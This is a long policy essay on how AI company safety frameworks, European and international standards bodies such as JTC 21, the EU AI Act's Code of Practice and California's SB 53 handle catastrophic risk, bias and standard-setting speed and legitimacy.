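OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Tracking a long list of minor problems could take up most of a safety team's limited time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Anthropic (2026) has recommended that legislation on advanced AI also use the category of "catastrophic risk", defined in line with California's Senate Bill 53.

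This argument depends mainly on whether a harm can be reversed. If a hiring tool treats women unfairly, the employer can withdraw it and a court can award compensation, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Discrimination also has its own laws, regulators and courts, whereas few people outside an AI company can check whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon.

Critics answer that repairable harms often go unrepaired. Applicants rejected by a tool seldom learn why, so few seek compensation. A harm that builds up over years can also fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, even if the total harm is enormous. A company cannot trace a causal pathway to a danger nobody has imagined, and SaferAI found that most companies had not committed to looking for such dangers.

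Some people who worry about catastrophe also think the lists are too short. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the 2025 version downgraded or excluded key areas of risk. One was persuasion, which OpenAI moved to its other policies in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Persuasive AI fits the tests poorly because it could influence an election without causing a disaster at any single moment.

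Limited attention is a good reason to give catastrophic risks more staff and stricter rules, but a weaker reason to leave other harms without published limits, since a large company can assign those harms to different teams. Meta says it already does this, but outsiders will find that work harder to judge, because in its framework Meta promises to report publicly on how it assessed and reduced the listed risks and makes no similar promise for gradual or partly repairable harms.

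The law can also widen a company's list of harms. OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company handles "systemic risks" under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Why bias does not fit a capability threshold

Capability thresholds are based on the idea that more capable models are more dangerous, but this doesn't hold for bias. A weak model can be as biased as a strong one, and the same model may do little harm when it drafts a birthday message but a lot when it ranks job applicants.

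Roberts and Ziosi explain that some bias comes from the model's training data, and some arises in use, for example from how a person words a request. A biased model may deny people something of value, such as a job interview, or repeat a demeaning stereotype, as language models often do about disability. Such stereotypes may hurt the people they describe even when they break no law.

A biased hiring model could harm thousands of people without meeting the companies' tests. Suppose employers use one model to screen a million applicants a year, half of them women, and its bias denies 2% of the women an interview they would otherwise have had. If those 10,000 women each lose $5,000 on average, the total is $50 million. OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is over $100 billion, more than 2,000 times as much. The harm also fails the "net new" test, because employers discriminated long before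 AI. Yet each woman has lost a fair chance at a job, which equality law exists to protect.

A developer could set a limit on unequal outcomes instead of on capability, but only for a particular use. Researchers have well-tested methods for software that sorts people into groups, such as rebalancing the data or correcting the results afterwards. These methods work because someone can count the outcomes, such as who got an interview. The outcomes of a chatbot's career advice are harder to count, and its developer may not know who is asking.

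### Can a technical committee decide what is fair?

Many of the 50 people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that standards bodies could settle ethical questions. Members of a standards committee have to present their disagreements as technical ones, which works well when they are deciding how to measure a device. One interviewee said that fairness depends much more on the circumstances, and that standards bodies have little tradition of dealing with such social questions. In this person's view, committees concentrate on what counts as a proper procedure and leave the underlying ethical issue unresolved.

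Others doubted that an international standard was possible, because delegations from countries with different values and equality laws would have to reach consensus on it. Even within one country, people disagree over whether fairness means applying the same procedure to everyone or achieving a particular distribution of results. Making a model fairer in either sense may reduce its accuracy or efficiency, and engineers cannot decide how much of either to give up from technical knowledge alone.

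The more optimistic interviewees thought committees could offer general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report on bias, treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. This works for a speech recogniser that misunderstands one accent more often than another, since fixing the errors also makes it fairer. It works less well for hiring, where a tool could predict with perfect accuracy whom a company's past managers would have chosen and so reproduce their prejudices.

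Committees can usefully specify how to compare error rates between groups, which data to keep and whom to consult, even if they cannot agree on a definition of fairness. Someone else then has to decide how large a difference in error rates is acceptable.

### The four-fifths rule in two countries

National laws differ, and one interviewee said that a standard based on the US "four-fifths rule" would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Under that rule, if an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, this may indicate discrimination.

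Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 76% of the men's, so the rule flags a possible problem. If the employer had interviewed 42 women, the figure would be 84% and the rule would not flag a problem.

The interviewee's claim is too strong. US federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as a rough way to spot possible discrimination. Passing did not automatically clear an employer, because smaller differences could also matter under the Guidelines.

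The UK's Equality Act 2010 sets no such percentage. If an employer's practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act does not forbid employers from calculating the ratio as a warning sign.

Two other uses of the rule could break UK law. Under a standard that treated 80% as proof of fairness, the employer with the 84% figure would pass, even if it could not justify the remaining gap. Software that raised women's scores until the ratio reached 80% could treat individual men less favourably because of their sex, which the Act generally prohibits. An international standard could avoid both problems by defining how to calculate the ratio and leaving each country to decide its legal significance.

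### Fundamental rights in European standards

JTC 21, the European AI committee, has to address these questions. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes the AI Act as having a "dual soul", a phrase borrowed from two legal scholars. The Act works like a product safety law, with technical standards filling in the detail, but it also aims to protect fundamental rights and democracy. A standard for hiring software that covered only physical injury would miss most of the reasons for regulating that software.

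The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, doubts that rights can be expressed in these terms.

The difficulty is clearest with residual risk. A car maker can estimate how often a brake will fail and accept a very low rate, because no brake is perfect. But an employer that unlawfully rejected a woman cannot defend itself by showing that it treated the other 10,000 applicants well, because treating them well does not offset the violation of her right. Besides the size of the harm, courts may consider what the employer was trying to achieve and whether it could have done so in a less harmful way, which a failure rate does not measure.

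Risk management can still help to protect rights. A company can test how often a face recognition system misidentifies people with darker skin, consult the people it affects and fix the problem before anyone is harmed. But the company should not treat the result as permission for the violations that remain. A company that followed a harmonised standard could still lose a discrimination case under laws other than the AI Act.

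Hennessy and Mügge report that the EU has begun to take a more direct part in working group discussions, in ways that it admits are exceptional, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights. Officials have a better claim than company engineers to decide such questions. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which depends on committees reaching their own consensus. Some of their evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, so readers cannot check all of it.

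In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also signed an agreement with CEN and CENELEC to cooperate in JTC 21. The agency will contribute its research and its knowledge of rights law, which few engineers have. All three organisations will also be permanent members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which will advise the Commission and the European AI Board. The agreement should make it harder for a working group to overlook a rights problem, but the national standards bodies still make the decisions.

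### Safety and security experts in JTC 21

Technical specialists disagree among themselves too. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, Hallensleben (2025), who chairs JTC 21, lists five "fundamental divergences" that the committee has to reconcile. The first is between the "safety and security communities". The others are between EU and non-EU companies, AI providers and the organisations that deploy AI, large and small companies, and industry and civil society.

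Hallensleben does not define "safety" here, so his remark is not evidence of a dispute with the AI safety community. In standards work, safety usually means preventing injury and damage, while security means resisting deliberate attack. The two aims can conflict. For example, a safety engineer may want anyone nearby to be able to stop a machine in an emergency, but a security engineer may want to restrict access to the stop control because an intruder could misuse it.

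Each group starts from different harms, which affects what the rules should cover. About 200 experts work directly in JTC 21, which has a separate working group for cybersecurity. Hallensleben therefore describes safety and security as different "worlds" whose standards interact in complex ways, and JTC 21 has set up a Technical Coherence Group to keep its documents consistent. He also reports attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards, which the committee counters partly by closely involving the Commission's AI Office.

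## Should formal standards bodies write rules for the most advanced models?

Committees such as JTC 21 need years to reconcile many interests, while AI companies release new models every few months. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should write general rules for well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to faster organisations. Their argument is convincing for detailed tests, which quickly become outdated, but less so for the question of who should have authority over the rules. Faster organisations usually give outsiders less say, and a company that writes its own safety framework can weaken it without anyone else's approval.

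### How Roberts and Ziosi studied the committees

Roberts and Ziosi held 50 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. They asked about existing AI standards, how well these suit advanced AI, and whether standards organisations or other bodies should fill the gaps. They could not have answered these questions from public records, because many organisations do not reveal who proposed or drafted a standard.

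The interviewers sought as wide a range of views as possible. Some interviewees wrote standards in formal committees, some worked for competing bodies such as industry consortia, and others used standards in government or business. This mix guarded against bias, since people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

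A sample chosen this way can show what problems exist, but not how common they are. Roberts and Ziosi often attribute a view to "several" or "multiple" interviewees, so readers cannot tell whether 5 people held it or 35. ISO also funded the research through a grant. The findings are unflattering to ISO, but the recommendations leave it with a substantial role.

The study covers only fairness in large language models. Roberts and Ziosi chose it because the subject is complex but relatively mature, and they do not claim that it represents every issue. Formal bodies might do better on catastrophic risk, because disagreements about fairness are partly moral, while experts can more easily agree on whether a model has written working malware. They might also do worse, because researchers had studied bias for years before anyone tested whether language models could help with biological weapons.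 The findings on adoption, participation and speed should apply more widely, since they mostly concern how the organisations work.

### Who adopts the standards and who writes them

Few companies have adopted international AI standards, partly because industry consortia and AI safety institutes publish so many other documents on the same subjects. Interviewees said people felt overwhelmed. A company can also choose the document that is easiest for it to meet, a practice known as forum shopping. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI work, has been adopted more widely than most. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Infosys have announced that they are certified to it.

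Committee work takes a lot of time, and large companies can more easily pay people to do it. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay specialists well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, by which time a short project could be over.

According to the interviewees, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the committees at the time. The committees therefore lacked some of the people who build frontier models. They also lacked many of those who speak for the public, and both groups matter for rules on these models.

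Wider participation can slow the work further. Some interviewees said that new members who could not attend regularly would reopen questions that a group had nearly settled. NIST and the AI Standards Hub have tried a lighter approach, in which more people comment on drafts and the organisers pass the comments to the committees. Some civil society members doubted that they would have real influence without full participation. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South.

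Outsiders cannot easily check who does JTC 21's work. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports over 160 participants at its meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, while CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries. Neither source breaks its figure down by employer. European organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses all reported on their work at the meeting, as did the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

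Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It had asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, but the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, she noted that the committee would have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. That strengthens the case for publishing who the experts work for, because their employers may benefit from particular choices.

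The Commission has registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. They explain the law and warn of problems early, but they cannot vote and do not draft the standards.

### Nine doublings in three years

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and AI models can improve a great deal in that time. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months.

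At that rate, the length of tasks that models can manage would double nine times in 36 months, a 512-fold increase. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks when a committee started work, its successor could manage 512-hour tasks, about 13 weeks of full-time work, by the time the standard came out. Nobody could yet confirm such a result, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

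Some rules go out of date faster than others. A test of one-hour hacking tasks would soon be useless, because every new model would pass it. But a rule barring managers from approving a release alone if their bonus depends on it would suit current and later models equally well. A committee that takes three years to write a standard therefore has to avoid details that depend on what models can do today.

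SC 42's own vocabulary shows how a standard can become outdated. The committee published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, in 2022, just before chatbots became popular. By June 2025 it was in the last stage of amending the document, mainly to cover generative AI. By November it was planning another amendment for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, according to a later ETUC newsletter. The committee amended the vocabulary instead of replacing it, which suggests that most of the terms still worked, but for about three years the official vocabulary lacked terms for the systems that most people were discussing.

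### Replacing the formal bodies

ISO tried to develop standards for the internet but had little success, because the internet's supporters preferred newer bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi consider whether newer organisations should also take the lead on standards for advanced AI, and decide against it.

Their main reason is that internet standards let systems work together, so companies wanted to follow them, whoever wrote them. Rules on dangerous capabilities limit harm, so companies need outside pressure to adopt them. Formal bodies can help supply this pressure because governments already rely on their standards and there are established ways to certify companies against them. A new organisation would have to build both from nothing.

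A new process can work if a government supports it. The EU used a separate Code of Practice for foundation models instead of waiting for a standards committee to write the rules. Hallensleben explains that the AI Office directed the process and kept the power to decide, whereas national standards bodies from about 25 countries hold that power in JTC 21. Outside experts began drafting the Code in September 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A public authority that can settle disputes can therefore produce rules much faster than a committee. The disadvantage is that companies, campaigners and national standards bodies can advise on the text but cannot vote it down.

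### Speeding them up

ISO already has faster routes. It can approve specifications that outside organisations have finished, fast-track some other documents, and publish a technical specification on a subject that is not yet ready for a full standard. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes would still be slower than the work of consortia and safety institutes. They also warn that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences approved.

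JTC 21's work has been a test of how much a formal standards body can speed up. The timeline by Pouget and colleagues and later statements from CEN-CENELEC show that its expected completion date has moved repeatedly.

| Date | Expected completion of the AI Act standards |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 30 April 2025, the Commission's original deadline |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
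| April 2025 | Partly in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Shortly after 2 August 2026 for most of them |
| October 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Hallensleben, who chairs the committee, attributes the time pressure to an unusually broad range of interests and to participants who put their own interests above a timely compromise. He lists as separate challenges that some of the work is at the frontier of research, that experts interpret the AI Act differently, and that the committee has to fit its work around international standards with their own content and timetables.

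On 30 September 2025, to make up time, the boards that oversee the work stopped registering new projects that the Commission had not requested, though they admitted that some of these met a real demand. The pause would last until the committee had held public enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. A proposal for a standard on frontier models would presumably have had to wait, since the Commission's request covers high-risk systems.

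Two weeks later, the boards allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. They also asked that small groups of experts already active in the committee finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC.

Both measures reduced consultation. Most members of a working group would now comment on a nearly finished text instead of writing it together. If the committee skipped the formal vote, it would also publish the standard before dealing with comments from the enquiry. A consumer group might point out, for example, that a clause on bias testing left out people with disabilities. The committee could agree and still publish the clause unchanged, leaving the correction for the next version. Companies could meanwhile build their systems around the flawed text.

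CEN-CENELEC defended the measures by saying it had consulted its partners, including organisations representing wider social interests. National bodies and others could still comment during the enquiry, and the committee would begin the next version immediately after publication. Some of the committee's experts were not satisfied, and the law firm CMS reported that several members had warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. According to ETUC, the chair responded with a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account.

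The history of EN 18286, the standard on quality management, suggests that cutting the last stages saves relatively little time. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission requested the standard in May 2023, and the committee approved the project 17 months later, in October 2024. Drafting took another year. The enquiry ran from October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 11 June as the closing date of the formal vote, so this standard seems to have kept that stage.

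The standard was out by July 2026, about 38 months after the request. The period between the enquiry and the end of the formal vote took less than five of those months. Most of the time went on agreeing what to write and writing it, where the small drafting groups could help more.

The other standards are further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the following subjects as under development in July:

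- risk management;
- logging, transparency and human oversight;
- cybersecurity;
- bias and the quality of data sets;
- conformity assessment.

The risk management standard is the closest European counterpart to the companies' frontier safety frameworks. The committee's draft for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May. In Germany the enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Even if the committee skipped the formal vote and put off dealing with the comments, it then had only seven weeks to meet the target of late 2026.

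These delays also affect people outside the committee. When the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that standards and guidelines should be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but makes job applicants wait longer for the Act's protection.

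### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi would prefer formal bodies to concentrate on established problems, which they call "trailing-edge", and faster organisations to take on new, "leading-edge" ones. ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s because it has struggled to respond to new technologies.

The division relies on the difference between a standard and a technical specification. A single standard can be enough for a shipping container, because a factory can build and test the container from the dimensions and performance requirements in the standard. A standard for frontier models could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, but it would soon be out of date if it also listed the test questions. Those would go in a separate specification, which experts could revise more often.

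For a frontier model, the work might be divided like this:

| Rule in the standard | Detail in the specification |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | The tasks, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts |
| Test again after a major change | How much improvement counts as a major change |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Which protections work against current methods of attack |
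| Report serious incidents | What information each report must contain |

Safety institutes and consortia have the technical staff to write specifications for the most advanced models, and MLCommons already publishes safety benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi want the formal bodies to partner with these organisations instead of competing with them. Companies would then have fewer overlapping documents to choose from, which would make forum shopping harder.

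Formal committees may be able to offer only process rules at present, even for less advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum amount of lead because they have laboratory tests and long experience. They doubt that JTC 21 can set similar limits for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and too new. They expect the committee's standards to rely on expert judgement instead.

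The boundary between the two kinds of document is less clear in practice than the table suggests. According to ETUC's November newsletter, SC 42 is already writing technical specifications on red-teaming and assessing the quality of systems that generate text. The committee could therefore duplicate the consortia's work, or publish details that become outdated before it can revise them.

A general rule can also require almost nothing if it lacks detail. A company could comply with "test for dangerous abilities" by running one easy test. The standard would then give customers false confidence until someone wrote a good specification, and the organisations involved could take years to agree on who should write it.

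The hardest choice is how the standard should refer to the specification. If it names a particular edition, such as version 2 of a benchmark, it will eventually require an outdated test. If it always refers to the latest edition, the test stays current, but whoever maintains the benchmark can change what companies must do without a vote by the standards committee. For example, if a consortium of AI companies maintained the benchmark and made it easier, the standard would become weaker without any change to its text.

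Public safety institutes would be more independent of the companies than an industry consortium, but few of them have strong ties to the standards bodies. A formal committee could instead set conditions for any specification that companies use to meet its standard. It might require the organisation responsible for the specification to publish drafts, answer comments, have people outside the AI companies review each test, and withdraw the test after a year unless the reviewers approve it again. The committee would then only need to know what makes a review trustworthy and could leave the design of the latest tests to others.

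### When a company can rewrite its own rules

Each company controls its own frontier safety framework, so it can change the framework without the delays of a standards committee. It can cover a new danger or adopt a better test as soon as its leaders agree, but it can remove a promise just as quickly.

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

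This argument makes some sense. If one of five similar companies stopped, the other four would continue, and the company that stopped might lose the chance to study the most advanced models and influence how others handle them. Anthropic also made the change openly and introduced its Risk Reports in the same revision.

But the new condition removes the promise to pause when competitors are close, which is when the public would need it most. A company with a long lead can stop for a few months and lose little, whereas a company with close competitors will be tempted to release a model before its safeguards are ready. Every company can also use the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. OpenAI had already said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news site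 Transformer titled its report on Anthropic's revision *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

Governments, customers and other companies had no vote on the revision. In ISO, national members would have to approve in ballots any change that weakened a requirement. But a company can stop following a voluntary standard, so the ballots would do more to keep the requirement in the standard than to make the company meet it.

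Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, announced in 2025, did not prevent the revision either. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not when it should stop developing a model. A company can therefore comply with a process standard and still abandon its most important promises.

### Weighing speed against legitimacy

The slow voting procedures of formal standards bodies make it hard to add a stricter rule or to remove one. Whether this slowness helps or harms depends on the rule. A test for hacking ability does the most harm when it is out of date, so a fast organisation should maintain it. A rule about who can stop a release should stay the same from one model to the next. The main danger is that someone will drop it under commercial pressure, so a formal body is better suited to writing it.

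A slow process is not necessarily legitimate. JTC 21 has worked for more than five years, and the public still cannot see which organisations employ its experts. The committee does hold a public enquiry and give each country's standards body a vote, so people outside the largest companies can object before a text becomes final. The measures of October 2025 weakened that protection for a modest saving of time. Publishing the experts' affiliations would make the committee more legitimate without delaying any draft. More funding for civil society would help its members attend regularly, so groups would reopen fewer settled questions.

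Formal bodies could also address the weakness in company frameworks with a standard that requires a developer that wants to weaken a safety commitment to give several months' notice, publish its reasons and have independent experts review the change first. The committee would not need to predict what the next models can do or decide whether a company should ever pause. A company in Anthropic's position could still have dropped its pledge, but outsiders would have had time to respond before the change took effect. A developer would probably accept such a limit only if a law or an important customer required it.

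## How do laws connect safety frameworks and standards?

European and American lawmakers have begun to apply some of this legal pressure, but they use standards differently. The EU's AI Act gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain standards. California requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take account of standards, but doesn't specify which ones to follow.

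The AI Act relies on harmonised standards from JTC 21 for high-risk systems, and on a Code of Practice for general-purpose models until harmonised standards for those models exist. One product can involve both sets of rules. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants and builds it on another firm's language model, the company must meet the high-risk rules and the model's developer must meet the rules for general-purpose models.

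### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

Pouget and colleagues describe a process that begins and ends with the Commission:

1. The Commission drafts a request that lists the parts of the law the standards should cover. It refines the draft with the European standards organisations, which may refuse it but usually accept.
2. JTC 21 writes the standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish them.
3. The Commission checks whether the published text matches its request and the Act.
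4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

The citation creates a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that suspects a breach has to show that the system does not comply.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 deals with quality management, so the seller of the hiring software could rely on it for that part of the Act. The seller would still have to argue from the legal text that it had dealt properly with bias, human oversight and cybersecurity.

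Many existing international standards could not support the presumption of conformity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a document containing only guidance cannot do so. The standards must also protect people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. ISO/IEC 23894 meets neither requirement, because it offers only guidance and builds on ISO 31000's definition of risk.

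JTC 21 therefore had to write much of its material from scratch. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, partly because of JTC 21's delays, the high-risk rules will apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

If the standards are late again, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" as a temporary substitute. The Commission has also proposed wider changes to European standard-setting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, companies could support their claims of conformity with interim results and, under certain conditions, with specifications from outside the formal standards bodies. A testing method from an industry consortium could then gain some legal weight without first becoming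 a European standard. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to consider the proposal.

### Who wrote the Code for general-purpose models?

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, when JTC 21 was still drafting the standards for high-risk AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* presents the Code as a response to this gap between rules and standards.

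The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups behind the safety chapter. Bengio is a computer scientist who has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who had both worked on connecting AI safety with standards.

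In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk rules. They warn that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. A chapter written for a few rich developers would then also apply to companies with far fewer staff.

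### What a developer has to do under the safety chapter

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a developer must complete before it releases a model in the EU:

1. Write a Safety and Security Framework, approve it at least two weeks before the release, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the systemic risks from the model and describe how each could lead to harm.
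3. Analyse each risk with model evaluations and other evidence, and estimate its probability and severity.
4. Compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision to go ahead.

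The developer normally updates the report at least every six months while the model is one of its most capable. The developer also reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Most of this process has a close counterpart in company frameworks, in risk management standards or in both.

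| Stage | Closer to company frameworks | Closer to risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A fixed list of severe risks | A structured search for other risks |
| Analysis | Model evaluations, red-teaming and early checks at set trigger points | Estimates of probability and severity |
| Decision | Risk levels based on a model's capabilities | Written criteria for each risk and for the overall risk |
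| Treatment | Refusals, filters, gradual release and protection of the weights | A new assessment after the safeguards are in place |
| Responsibility | Reports on individual models | Separate roles for managing, monitoring, overseeing and checking risk |

The fixed list has four entries, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers cannot leave out any of these risks on the grounds that it is hard to measure, as OpenAI did when it kept nuclear weapons and persuasion off its main list.

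The rules on responsibility are stricter than most of the frameworks Ziosi and colleagues compared. A company can satisfy them by giving oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on 28 October, relates these rules to good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for companies.

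The chapter gives formal standards a smaller role than its structure might suggest. A recital says companies "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same matters. A developer must also explain in its Model Report how far its security measures match relevant international standards "or other relevant guidance". The chapter's example of such guidance is a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights.

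### Who decides what risk is acceptable under the Code?

Under the Code, each developer still chooses its own limit. It must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify how those levels keep the risk acceptable. But it can estimate the risk with a word such as "moderate", which two companies could use for very different chances of disaster. The Code makes companies explain their limits, as some critics of the frameworks wanted, but it does not set a public limit like those nuclear operators face.

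Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, even if it has close competitors. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and in 2026 narrowed its own pledge to pause. Within the Code's scope, it would still have to withhold a model whose risks it judged unacceptable.

A company could instead loosen its criteria. It would have to record how and why it changed its framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. This is weaker than several months' notice and an outside review, but the regulator would learn of the change quickly and could question it.

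The framework must also be "state of the art", which should prevent a company from falling far behind its peers. This requirement can become stricter as methods improve, without any change to the text. But the Code's glossary defines "best practice" by what developers of such models accept, so the companies have some collective influence over how demanding the rules are.

### The legal weight of a signature

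The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer tested its model too lightly. If the developer had followed a cited standard on testing, the AI Office would have to show that the law required more. If the developer had instead signed the Code, it could point to the relevant measure but would have to persuade the AI Office that its tests met that measure.

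The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to meet the rules on transparency and copyright in other ways. No Chinese developer is on the list. Many signatories are too small to face the systemic-risk rules soon, so the total is a poor measure of how widely the safety chapter applies.

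Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that he thought went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act, so its refusal affects only how it demonstrates compliance.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission has not named them. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

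### Has the Commission asked for standards on general-purpose models?

As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act allows such a request, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows, but the current work of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, covers these models only as components of high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first.

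There is a good case for waiting to set a standard. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a standard that adopted a weak method would give companies a legal advantage for using it. The AI Office will also soon learn from Model Reports and its own inquiries which parts of the Code work.

A standard requested in 2027 could take years to arrive, and until then developers will have no presumption of conformity to rely on. The Commission could reduce the delay by first requesting standards on more settled subjects, such as how to divide responsibility within a company or what an incident report should contain.

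The chairs of the safety chapter proposed regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Reviewers could also decide which measures were mature enough to pass to a standards committee. The committee would then start with a text that companies had already used. JTC 21 had no such text when it started on the high-risk standards.

### How California's law treats standards

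California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

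The law does not name any standard or require a developer to adopt one in full. A developer might explain that it uses ISO 31000 to organise its risk assessments but relies on its own tests for biological weapons. The duty is weak on its own, because a vague sentence about having considered relevant standards might also satisfy the law's wording.

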